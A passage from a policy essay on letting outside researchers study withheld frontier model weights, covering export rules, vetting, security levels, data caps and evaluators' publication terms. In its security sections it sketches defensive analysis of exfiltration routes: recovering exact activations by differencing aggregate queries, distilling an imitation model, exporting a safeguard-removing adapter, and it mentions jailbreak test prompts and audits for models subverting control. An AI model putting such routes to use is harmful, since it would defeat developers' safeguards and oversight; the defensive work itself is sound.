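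The British scheme spares universities from investigating their own students. But the certificate covers a planned course or research project, and officials issue it before anyone knows which files the person will ask to see. The 2007 committee rejected relying entirely on visas, partly because visa staff usually can't judge the security implications of fast-moving research.

The committee described the United States as the only country in the multilateral export control groups that controlled deemed exports, but Australia has since adopted its own control. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 makes it an offense to supply listed technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit, but exempts citizens and permanent residents of many partner countries.

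The Australian act makes an exception to this offense for fundamental research. The results must be intended for public disclosure or be of a kind that researchers ordinarily share, and there must be no security or defense restrictions on disclosing them. Unlike the American definition, the exception doesn't mention proprietary restrictions, so an Australian group that agreed to keep a developer's trade secrets might find it easier to call its work fundamental research. Like the American exclusion, though, the exception would be a poor fit for the weights themselves.

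The British and Australian schemes would both treat the invented group differently than the American rule would. In Britain, the member born in Iran would probably need a certificate if their only citizenship were Iranian, because a US green card doesn't make someone a US citizen. If the weights were on Australia's control list, Australia would exempt the British member but not the Indian or Chinese members.

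### The eight researchers under each approach

The table below gives each member of the group an invented background, chosen to show where the two approaches lead to different decisions. In the nationality column, an order like the June letter is in force and no one has received a license yet. In the last column, the custodian vets everyone, including US citizens, and treats fine-tuning as the most sensitive work because it can disable safeguards.

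| Member | Background | Nationality rule | Graded vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen, professor | No notable foreign ties or debts | Continues | All work, including fine-tuning |
| US citizen, engineer | Large unexplained debts | Continues | Hosted experiments; no fine-tuning until the debts are explained |
| US citizen, statistician | Paid part-time post at a Shanghai university | Continues | No hosted access while the payments continue |
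| Permanent resident born in Iran | Left at age four; no contacts there | Continues | All work, including fine-tuning |
| British postdoctoral researcher | No contacts of concern | Stops | All work, including fine-tuning |
| Indian postdoctoral researcher | Left a job at a listed Indian organization years ago | Stops | Hosted experiments after questions about the job |
| Chinese doctoral student | Ten years in the US; parents in Chengdu | Stops | Probably hosted experiments; no fine-tuning |
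| Chinese visiting scholar | Still on a Chinese university's payroll | Stops | No hosted access; can work on open-weight models |

Under an ordinary listed control, the results in the nationality column would be less severe. The British member might qualify for a license exception, and BIS has historically approved most license applications for the others. But the statistician would have full access under either control, despite having the same kind of financial tie as the visiting scholar.

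The doctoral student is the hardest case. A reviewer who applied the substantive-contacts test literally would refuse the student because of their parents, but ignoring the parents would mean missing a real way to put pressure on the student. Allowing hosted experiments but not fine-tuning is a reasonable compromise only if the custodian's machines would stop the student from copying the weights.

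The group can make vetting easier by dividing up the work. If only three people need to run fine-tuning jobs, only those three need the most intrusive checks. The others can design experiments, write general analysis code and study results that the custodian has approved for release. Anyone who needs deeper access later can apply for it, which also gives the custodian a reason to ask whether anything has changed since the last check.

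## Writing the control plan

Once a custodian has decided who may work on a model, someone has to write a plan for keeping everyone else away from it. In export control, this is called a technology control plan. University plans cover most of the subjects that a plan for withheld weights would need. But they rely heavily on authorized people being honest, and universities are weakest at checking whether their own precautions work.

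### What a university plan contains

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for six elements in a plan, from management commitment to self-evaluation. These are only headings, so universities write their own forms. Texas A&M University's *Technology Control Plan (TCP)* is a blank form for civilian technology under the EAR, and the camera lab could fill it in without much trouble.

For a single project, management commitment means that four people sign the control plan: the professor in charge, the university's export control officer, and the managers responsible for the building and the computers. Each acknowledges that they could be personally liable for an unlawful disclosure.

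For physical security, the preferred arrangement on the form is a locked laboratory that no other project uses. If the camera lab has to share a room, it keeps the camera and its manuals in a locked cabinet and keeps everyone else out while using them, with a sign on the door if necessary.

Under the information security rules, researchers may read controlled files only on university laptops, which they may never take abroad with the files on them. They may not copy the files to USB drives or photocopy the manuals without permission. Some members can change files and others can only read them.

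Personnel screening is much less thorough. Staff look at a passport, birth certificate or green card to confirm that someone is a US person. A foreign member may join if the export control officer finds that the person's citizenship is not restricted for that technology, or that a license or exception covers them. The form has no questions about debts or foreign salaries.

Before getting access, everyone takes a basic export control course and is briefed on the plan. Afterward, the export control officer monitors compliance "periodically", and the computer manager tests the security measures and reports the results. The form doesn't set dates for these checks or require a log of who opened which file, so a lab could follow it exactly and still be unable to tell if a member had copied the manuals. If the lab has a deemed export license, it must tell the Bureau of Industry and Security once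 a year whether the foreign person's immigration or job status has changed, but that report wouldn't reveal copying either.

Other universities' documents cover some of what is missing. The University of Michigan's *Guidance for the TCP Security Checklist* bars personal phones and tablets from controlled data and tells researchers to talk only where nobody else can overhear. It also keeps a plan in force until every controlled item has left the university or no longer exists. Tennessee Tech's *Technology Control Plan Template* asks how the lab will handle people who lose their jobs or move to new projects. A best-practice article on the University of South Alabama's website includes both audits and self-evaluation in its list of elements.

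### How well universities follow their plans

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has examined university compliance at least twice. For *Export Controls* (2006), its staff visited 13 universities. Most of them tried to avoid needing controls by keeping their research within the fundamental research exclusion. They screened contracts for limits on publication, tried to negotiate those limits away, and sometimes turned the work down if negotiation failed.

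When export controls applied, some universities staffed the work only with people who needed no license, such as US citizens and permanent residents. Others moved the work to off-campus laboratories. All six university-run laboratories that GAO visited controlled access with measures such as badges and computer passwords, which were less common on the main campuses.

Universities almost never applied for deemed export licenses. In fiscal year 2006, industry accounted for 99.7% of the 865 that Commerce processed, which leaves about three for everyone else. Universities may have rarely needed licenses, or they may not have realized when they needed one. GAO couldn't tell, because neither Commerce nor State had analyzed which campus research might be subject to controls.

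For withheld weights, universities' practice of moving controlled work off campus is more useful than their reliance on the exclusion, which doesn't cover such weights. Long before anyone asked them to hold a frontier model, universities had concluded that an open campus is a poor place to keep something secret.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2020) was more systematic. GAO staff chose nine universities of different sizes and regions from the 292 that spent more than $15 million a year on research. They interviewed about 80 officials and compared the answers with eight elements drawn from Commerce and State guidelines. The eight elements describe a compliance program for a whole university, whereas the six on BIS's shorter list describe the plan for one project. BIS's *Export Compliance Toolkit* still recommends a program with eight elements.

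| Element of a compliance program | What GAO found at the nine universities |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | All nine met it fully or partly |
| Authorizing exports and tracking controlled items | Eight met it fully |
| Recordkeeping | All nine met it fully |
| Reporting violations | All nine met it fully |
| Risk assessment | Four did none |
| Training | Two had no formal training |
| Internal audits | Four did them only partly or not at all |
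| Written compliance manual | Four had none |

The seven universities with the largest research budgets generally followed the guidelines, and the two with the smallest had more gaps. Some of the nine also kept separate computer networks for controlled data, which a weights program would need.

These results probably make universities look better than they are, because GAO scored the policies that officials described and did not check whether anyone followed them. GAO also did not choose the nine universities at random, so the results can't be generalized to all 292. The pattern is still worrying for weights. Universities did best at keeping records and having a procedure for reporting violations, but a procedure for reporting a theft is of little use if nobody notices the theft. Institutions need risk assessments and audits to find out whether their security works. At three of the four universities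 with weak audits, the export control officer reviewed some of the office's own processes and no outside group had checked the program.

GAO also found a problem on the government's side. Officials at four of the nine universities said that Defense Department staff misunderstood fundamental research. Some contracts contained export control clauses that didn't fit the work, and university associations complained of publication limits on projects that universities considered fundamental research. The department acknowledged that its officials had interpreted the rules inconsistently. It had a course on export controls but didn't require the officials who wrote the contracts to take it. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake if its scientists agreed to a project and its contracts office then added standard confidentiality terms.

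According to GAO's tracking, agencies have carried out three of its four recommendations. State satisfied two by publishing new guidelines in December 2022 with university examples and a section on risk assessment. Commerce satisfied the third by surveying university export officers and producing a brochure in September 2021. The Defense Department finished new guidance on fundamental research in August 2025, more than five years after the report, but as of March 2026 it had not taken steps to send the guidance to the officials who needed it.

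Commerce has since offered universities more than the brochure. BIS's *Export Compliance Resources for Academic Institutions* describes a program, announced in 2022, that assigns agents to advise selected universities. But GAO closed the recommendations because the agencies had improved their guidance and outreach, which doesn't show whether the four universities without risk assessments now do them.

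### Adapting the plan to weights

All six elements still make sense for a file of weights, but most of them need stronger measures.

| Element | In the camera lab | For withheld weights |
|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | Four responsible people sign | They sign too, and a security officer can stop the project at once |
| Physical security | Locked room or cabinet | Locked server cages that nobody enters alone |
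| Information security | Passwords, university laptops, no USB drives | Researchers use the weights but can't read the file; a limit on outgoing data |
| Personnel screening | Proof of US-person status | Graded vetting, including of US citizens |
| Training | Export course and a briefing | Also which outputs could help someone rebuild the model |
| Self-evaluation | Periodic monitoring | Logs the researchers can't edit; testers who try to steal the file |

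Information security changes the most. An authorized member of the camera lab may read the controlled manual, and the university relies on that person not to pass it on. A custodian of weights can let people use the weights without letting them read the file. The research institute RAND (2024) argues that this is practical because most uses don't require free access to the whole file, so the custodian can put the weights behind an interface that makes them hard to copy. The architecture is harder to protect because many engineers need to know it and it is short enough to memorize.

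The preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping weights in a "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines within a network that has no outside connections. Interpretability work and fine-tuning both happen inside the enclave, which runs only tested and signed code.

That rule would frustrate the invented group, whose members might write a new analysis script every day. The custodian could approve common operations in advance, such as averaging a layer's activations, and review only the new ones. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that permitted operations can add up to a forbidden one. Suppose the interface returns only averages over at least 500 tokens. A researcher could ask for the average over 500 tokens, then over the same 500 plus one more. Multiplying each average by its number of tokens and subtracting the first result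 from the second gives the exact activations for the extra token. The custodian has to check sequences of requests as well as single ones, or add a little random noise to each answer.

The draft standard requires screening everything that enters the network, including for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. A safety team's test set may consist largely of such prompts, and an automatic filter would probably reject them. The plan should therefore send them to a quarantined area for a person to review.

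The plan also has to specify what it covers besides the original file. UMass Amherst's security guidance mentions both copies of technical data and new data derived from it. A plan for model weights needs similar wording for activation readers and fine-tuned copies.

### How much a data cap helps

At 1 gigabit per second, someone could copy the hypothetical model's 1-terabyte file out of the building in about 2.2 hours, possibly before anyone had read the first alert. If the custodian limits outbound data to 10 gigabytes per day, copying the file takes 100 days.

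Ideally, the limit on data transfer is physical. A link that cannot carry more than 1 megabit per second passes at most 10.8 gigabytes a day, even if a hacker takes over every computer in the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues include a physical limit in their design for this reason. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted drives that people carry.

The cap also determines where the research can happen. One token's activations at one layer are 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, or 20 kilobytes. That layer's activations for a billion tokens, a reasonable amount for training interpretability tools, take up 20 terabytes, which is 20 times the size of the model. Sending them out under the cap would take about five and a half years, so the group has to run its analysis where the model is and take home only the results.

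| What leaves | Size | Time under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | 40 kilobytes | Less than a second |
| Average activations for 1,000 sets of prompts at 100 layers | 2 gigabytes | 5 hours |
| An adapter that removes the safeguards | 6.4 gigabytes | 15 hours |
| A small imitation of the model, with 5 billion parameters | 10 gigabytes | 1 day |
| The weights, compressed to half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 50 days |
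| The weights | 1 terabyte | 100 days |
| One layer's activations for a billion tokens | 20 terabytes | 2,000 days |

The cap works well against the last three items in the table, but the adapter and the small imitation can leave within a day. A malicious researcher with hosted fine-tuning could make the imitation by training a small model on the large one's answers inside the enclave, then export only the small one. It would be much less capable than the original but might keep a dangerous skill that the researcher had focused on. The adapter, at about 0.6% of the size of the weights, would be useful to anyone who got the original weights some other way. A custodian has to check what the outgoing files are to catch either one, because size alone won't identify them.

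Text needs a much lower limit. Ten gigabytes of English is around 2.5 billion tokens, so a cap designed to prevent theft of the weights would still let out enough of the model's answers each day to train a good imitation elsewhere. The group could easily do its work with a hundredth of that.

A daily cap can also fail if the custodian sets it up carelessly. If each of the eight members has their own allowance of 10 gigabytes, together they can remove the file in 12.5 days. Even a single shared allowance adds up to 1.8 terabytes over a six-month project, nearly twice the size of the file. The plan should therefore also cap the total for the whole project. A cap of 50 gigabytes would leave room for 25 copies of the averages in the table and equal only 5% of the weights.

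The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views may be right for different systems. A commercial service couldn't work under a tight cap because it has to send replies to millions of customers. A research group mostly needs to take out graphs, probes and averages, so it can tolerate a cap that would be too tight for a business.

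A network cap doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive, photographing a screen, or misusing the model on the custodian's own machines, such as by asking it to plan a cyberattack. It gives the custodian time to notice a theft only if someone checks the outgoing volume. With weekly checks, a thief using the full daily allowance gets at most 70 gigabytes, or 7% of the file, before the first check, but could take the whole file if nobody checked for four months.

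### Security levels, and what a campus could reach

RAND sorts protection for weights into five security levels, according to the attackers each should withstand:

- **SL1:** amateurs
- **SL2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts
- **SL3:** cybercrime groups and insiders
- **SL4:** standard operations by the leading cyber powers
- **SL5:** the operations that the most capable states consider top priorities

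At SL4, an organization bans unauthorized devices from its sites, occasionally tests its employees' integrity and tries to steal its own weights. It also needs four independent layers of security, because a state may know of several flaws that nobody else has found. SL5 requires eight layers, and a supervisor accompanies everyone who enters. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

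The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. A few thought SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people could have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, and others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that better interfaces would ease this conflict. This helps the case for researchers, because adding eight people who can run approved experiments is much less risky than adding eight who can read the weights file.

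Since March 2025, a nonprofit task force has been working out how companies could reach SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its participants include decision-makers at AI companies, data center operators and chip providers. Its work includes the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

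That requires starting early on anything slow to build, such as shielded buildings and new chips. Current AI chips encrypt some of their data, but their makers don't design them to withstand physical attacks. The task force is also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state.

GAO reviewed universities' compliance policies but didn't test their computers, so the security level a typical campus could meet is a matter of judgment. A well-run campus cluster could probably meet SL2. SL3 would mean protecting the weights from the university's own authorized users, which would require a separate network, a small dedicated staff and regular outside testing. Four of the nine universities GAO reviewed did not even have complete internal audits. SL4 looks out of reach for nearly any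 university, except perhaps at an off-campus laboratory that already does classified work.

SL2 might still be enough for some withheld models. If anyone can download an open-weight model that is almost as capable, no state will make stealing the withheld one a top priority. But the invented group wants to study a frontier model, which a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to get.

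### Three places to keep the model

The group could work with the model on a campus cluster, on the developer's premises, or in an enclave run by the government or a third party.

| | Campus cluster | Developer's premises | Government or third-party enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely security level | SL2; SL3 with a lot of work | Whatever the developer has | Up to the operator; possibly the highest |
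| Adds another copy of the weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who can see the group's experiments | The university | The developer | The operator |
| Foreign members | The university applies its own plan | The developer decides | May need clearances they can't get |
| Available now | For small projects | Yes | Mostly not |

**A campus cluster** gives the group the most freedom, and universities already have rules that could apply to it. UMass Amherst requires labs to keep controlled data encrypted on servers that the university administers. Under the University of Oregon's *Technology Control Plans*, giving a foreign national access to high-performance computing can itself require a plan. A single server with eight large AI chips can provide the memory needed to run a 1-terabyte model, which is slightly more than a terabyte, but fine-tuning takes several times more.

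Security is the main problem. RAND points out that protecting one copy of the weights well is worthless if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. If the developer keeps its own copy at SL3 and sends another to a campus at SL2, a thief only has to get past the SL2 protections. The developer would be exposing the whole company to that risk to help eight researchers.

If the group works on the developer's premises, the weights don't have to be moved. The group can use the same guards, logs and chips as the company's own staff, and the developer can add new tools to its existing security review instead of setting up a second one. But the company controls the machines, so it can watch the experiments and could cut off the group if it disliked the early results. The control plan can't solve this by itself, but it can at least require security staff to read the logs for signs of theft and not to pass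 the group's research questions to the company's managers.

Tighter security could also make remote access harder. Today a custodian can let researchers log in from a locked-down laptop at their university. The draft SL5 standard allows no connection to outside networks. A remote office can join only if its owner builds it to the same standard, which is based on the rules for rooms where officials handle classified intelligence. The eight researchers would then have to travel to the developer or persuade their university to build such a room.

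**A government or third-party enclave** would have a custodian other than the company whose model the group is examining. The government also has more experience than anyone else in protecting secrets from foreign states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level, and the resulting facilities could be used for research access.

An enclave run like a classified facility would suit this group badly, though. US security clearances are generally only for citizens, so it would probably exclude the four foreign members and the permanent resident, leaving three of the eight. A nonprofit operator could set its own vetting rules, but it would have to match the developer's security before the developer could sensibly send it a copy of the weights. The operator would also need money for hardware that might sit unused between projects.

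For now, it is best to use the frontier model only on the developer's premises and do everything else on the campus cluster. The group can develop its tools on open-weight models at the university, where nobody needs to sign code or track data volumes. It would then take the finished tools to the developer's machines and bring back only approved results.

This arrangement needs two linked plans. The developer's plan would cover the servers, the signed code, the data budget and the logs. The university's would cover the room where the eight log in, their laptops, and who may hear about the architecture at the weekly meeting. The university already knows how to write most of its plan, but it should add a yearly check by someone outside the export control office, because GAO found some of the largest gaps in this kind of review.

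## Setting terms for publication and independence

When the group works on the developer's machines, the contract has to specify who may read a draft paper and what they may remove from it. These terms affect the group's independence. If they are badly written, they can also bring the group's findings under export control, because the fundamental research exclusion covers only results that researchers are free to publish.

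### What a sponsor may check

BIS accepts two kinds of review by an outside sponsor. The sponsor may check that a paper doesn't compromise patent rights, as long as this delays the results only temporarily. It may also check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information that the sponsor gave the researchers. (A separate provision covers scientists who work for federal agencies.)

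The only purpose of each review must be to keep information the company supplied out of the publication. For example, a company that lends a camera lab a manual can read the lab's draft to make sure it contains none of the manual's drawings. If the contract also lets the company remove the lab's finding that the camera fails in cold weather, the exclusion no longer covers that finding, because the lab discovered it rather than receiving it from the company.

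Under guidance from the University of California, research no longer counts as fundamental if the sponsor will consider whether it wants to withhold results. The Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights* reaches much the same conclusion about any review right beyond the two that the regulation accepts.

The regulation doesn't say how many days a review may last. UMass Chan Medical School treats up to 90 days as acceptable in its screening questions. That is only one university's rule, and a longer review would not automatically fail, but a developer that asked for a year would have trouble arguing that the delay was temporary.

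### How universities handle the clause

University contract offices check for a few kinds of terms. Those on a Louisiana Tech checklist (2019) let the sponsor approve publications, refer to export controls beyond a promise to obey the law, restrict foreign participants or their access to project data, or let the sponsor claim the results as trade secrets. The sponsor may review publications, but the research loses the exclusion if the sponsor can approve them. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* also treats a ban on foreign participants as enough to end the exclusion, even if the researchers may publish everything.

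GAO found in 2006 that universities usually try to negotiate away clauses that restrict publication, and sometimes turn the work down. Suppose a developer sends a research group its standard confidentiality agreement, which forbids publication without written consent. The university would probably replace "consent" with "review" and give the developer 30 days to identify any confidential information it had supplied. The group would remove that information and could then publish, even if the developer disliked the conclusions.

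A university can still accept the broader clause. The project then needs a control plan for its results as well as its inputs, and UMass Chan warns of possible limits on foreign persons' participation. In the camera lab, a Chinese student might need a license to see a colleague's measurements. The hypothetical group would notice little at first, since most of its findings would fall outside the control lists, but it would lose its protection if controls were added later.

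Material the sponsor supplies is an input, so it stays controlled even after a permitted review. The older wording in *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), from COGR, an association of research universities, already treated sponsor-supplied material separately from the results.

### METR at Anthropic

The outside evaluators now working inside AI companies have negotiated over the same issues, mostly without reference to export law. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the broader of the two that developers announced in autumn 2026. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company.

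Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within preset categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within those categories. That is a lot of power for the company under examination to have, though its effect depends on how the company uses it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic evidently let METR publish this conclusion even though it was unwelcome.

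Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which seems broader than a right to redact only preset categories. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

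Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full report on November 27. White (2026) refused for the company on December 4 because the material was commercially sensitive, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne has a good argument, since a reason not to publish something isn't necessarily a reason to keep it from a legislature that will hold it in confidence. But every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, and the committee is not a party to the original agreement.

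Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a more general reason to publish evidence as well as verdicts. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's conclusion depends heavily on judgment. For example, METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither METR nor Anthropic was sure how to combine it, so other experts might have interpreted it differently.

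Redaction rights don't always do this much damage. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no redactions were important to its conclusions. The November study, by contrast, concerned how fast Anthropic improves its models, which is much closer to what a competitor wants to know.

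Anthropic gives most outside evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish than it gives METR. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. None of these organizations is a university group.

### The four organizations at OpenAI

OpenAI gives each outside organization access according to the question it is studying. This can include source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). The organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already asked in September for time to fix problems before the findings were published.

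Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for its two planned reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

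METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can sample the model's checkpoints, records of its attempts, and the output of OpenAI's monitoring systems, and it sets its own priorities within that run. There is only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of the monitoring systems themselves.

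**Goodfire**, an interpretability company, will use its own tools to analyze model internals. Of the four projects, this is the closest to what the hypothetical group wants to do. Goodfire plans to publish findings as the work progresses, although its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the project looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, but it does show that OpenAI will let outsiders run interpretability tools on its models.

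Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the most detailed terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar problems. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read the models' raw reasoning and bring some of their own tools.

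OpenAI approves the staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but nothing else. It can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about unreleased models, however worrying, but the complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

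Critics have focused on access to people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone with a complaint. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

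### Whether these terms would pass the exclusion's test

None of these organizations appears to rely on the exclusion, and nothing they produce is likely to need a license today. The test is still useful because a university would have to apply it before signing similar terms.

| Arrangement | Access | What the developer can hold back | Who or what is left out | Would the results qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
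| METR at Anthropic | Similar to internal risk teams | Preset categories, as Anthropic interprets them; in November, any non-public information | Other evaluators, who get less | Only if the categories stop at what Anthropic supplied |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Confidential information, including evidence | Employees OpenAI hasn't approved | Probably not all of them |
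| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Confidential information; delays on request | Other training runs, at first | Probably not all of them |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals | Confidential information; delays on request | Outside readers, for much of the work | Probably not all of them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected tests | Non-public information; everything about unreleased models | Staff OpenAI rejects | No for unreleased models; doubtful for the rest |

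Words such as "non-public" and "confidential" are too broad. An evaluator's own discovery is non-public until the evaluator publishes it, so a right to redact non-public information covers discoveries as well as the developer's secrets. In practice, Anthropic may have removed mostly data that it had supplied, which a sponsor is allowed to protect. But a compliance office has to judge the contract before anyone knows how the developer will use it.

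The two permitted reviews, to protect a patent and to check for information the company supplied, also don't cover delays for safety. If OpenAI asks an evaluator to wait while it repairs a weakness, the evaluator's result would be outside the exclusion until the wait ended. A new authorization for research on weights could resolve this conflict between good safety practice and the export rule by permitting a short delay for repairs.

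It is also unclear whether a developer that provides access but no money counts as a "sponsor". OpenAI would probably count because it paid for Transluce's computing. Under the rule's wording, a developer that paid for nothing might have no right to review the paper, which would be strange, since its secrets would need just as much protection.

A study could pass the test and still not be independent. A developer could leave the paper unedited but admit only friendly researchers, or end the project after an embarrassing first result. The evaluators' agreements have better protections against this, such as Transluce's right to report refused requests and Apollo's right to explain how redactions affected its conclusions. The hypothetical group should ask for both rights and the narrow review that universities insist on.

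Readers of the paper would still be unable to repeat the experiments. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, EconoTimes reports. Besides preserving the model, the developer could let a second approved group rerun the main experiments.

### Knowledge that leaves lawfully

Under a narrow review clause, the group can share nearly everything it discovers with anyone, including a foreign laboratory that builds competing models. Some members of Congress think the export control exclusion already lets too much knowledge out this way.

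For *CCP on the Quad* (2024), staff of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the House education committee searched for papers that acknowledged US defense or intelligence funding and had coauthors at Chinese institutions. Over about a decade, they counted roughly 8,800 such papers with Defense Department funding and 185 with intelligence agency funding. More than 2,000 of the defense-funded papers had coauthors with direct ties to China's defense research and industrial base. The committees wanted much tighter limits on federally funded researchers' work with Chinese institutions that have military ties.

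The select committee's *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 with Pentagon support and Chinese partners. More than half involved organizations linked to China's defense sector. About 700 grants, worth over $2.5 billion, had supported the papers, though that money would also have paid for a great deal of other work. The committee called for an end to Pentagon funding of research with Chinese organizations that the government had already identified as security risks. In December 2025 it published a similar study of the Energy Department and counted more than 4,300 papers over the same two years.

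These counts show that American defense money supports a lot of work with institutions that serve the Chinese military, but they don't measure how much China gained from it. Anyone can read a published paper, whether or not it has a Chinese coauthor. A coauthor also gets early knowledge of the results and practical know-how from working on the project, which also worried the Corson panel in 1982. Counting papers doesn't separate coauthors who learned to build a sensor from those who supplied a statistical table.

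The universities named in the 2024 study disputed parts of it. Georgia Tech denied that its joint institute in China had conducted research or transferred technology, but it had already decided to leave the partnership. The University of California, Berkeley, said its researchers only do work whose results they share openly, and it was also withdrawing from a joint institute. Berkeley's answer describes the exclusion accurately but doesn't address the committees' complaint that open results can also help a foreign military.

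Two advisory bodies have examined the tradeoff between openness and security. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended in *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) that the government reaffirm NSDD-189 and treat hidden foreign ties mainly as a problem of research integrity. Its *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) advised the National Science Foundation to be cautious about attaching access or publication controls to its grants. The National Academies' *Protecting U.S. Technological Advantage* (2022) favored managing specific risks and investing in research over trying to keep whole technologies inside the country. Academics have an interest in openness, but many JASON members also do classified work, so their advice is hard to dismiss as indifference to security.

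Congress has mostly tried to restrict funding rather than rewrite the exclusion. The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal science funding to researchers who had recently worked with certain institutions in China and other adversary countries. The House included it in its defense bill in September 2025. Universities objected that it was too broad, and negotiators dropped it from the final act that December. The 2026 measures from the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation also concern funding and partners. The exclusion seems not to have changed in either year.

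The committee's method would treat the hypothetical group's two Chinese members differently because it is based on institutional affiliation rather than citizenship. If the Pentagon funded the project, a paper by the doctoral student would not count, since the student's only affiliation is American. A paper by the visiting scholar, who is still on a Chinese university's payroll, probably would count.

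### Which findings the group should hold back

A finding about a withheld model can help a rival build a similar one or help someone misuse the model. The group needs separate rules for these risks because the first mainly concerns the developer's property, while the second concerns public safety and usually becomes less urgent once the developer has fixed the problem.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives a usable test for the second kind. It defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible weakness that people widely agree is undesirable, that could give malicious actors meaningful help in the near term, and that has a feasible technical fix. Transluce tells the developer about these before the public. The policy classifies most problems with how a model acts as behavioral flaws instead, so a developer can't delay a paper just by calling an embarrassing behavior a security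 problem.

The invented group could adopt the proposed schedule below, which starts on the day the group sends the developer a draft. Thirty days gives the developer enough time to read a paper, and 90 days is a common deadline for disclosing software flaws.

| Finding | Who could benefit | What happens | Public by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a hidden objective, and how sure the group is | Users and other safety researchers | The group publishes it | Day 30 |
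| How often the method found a planted objective | Other auditors; possibly someone trying to evade an audit | The group publishes it | Day 30 |
| Design details the developer supplied | Rivals | The group removes them | When the developer agrees |
| A training insight the group worked out itself | Rivals | The group publishes it without the supplied details | Day 30, or day 40 if disputed |
| A prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards | Attackers | The group reports the weakness but holds back the prompt | Day 90 |
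| A recipe for training the safeguards away | Anyone who steals the weights | The group describes the result without the recipe | No fixed date |

A 90-day limit is easier to defend for a withheld model than for an open one, because the developer can repair every copy. If the developer can't retrain the model in time, it can at least block the dangerous prompt with a filter. The last row has no deadline because repairing the hosted model would not fix a stolen copy.

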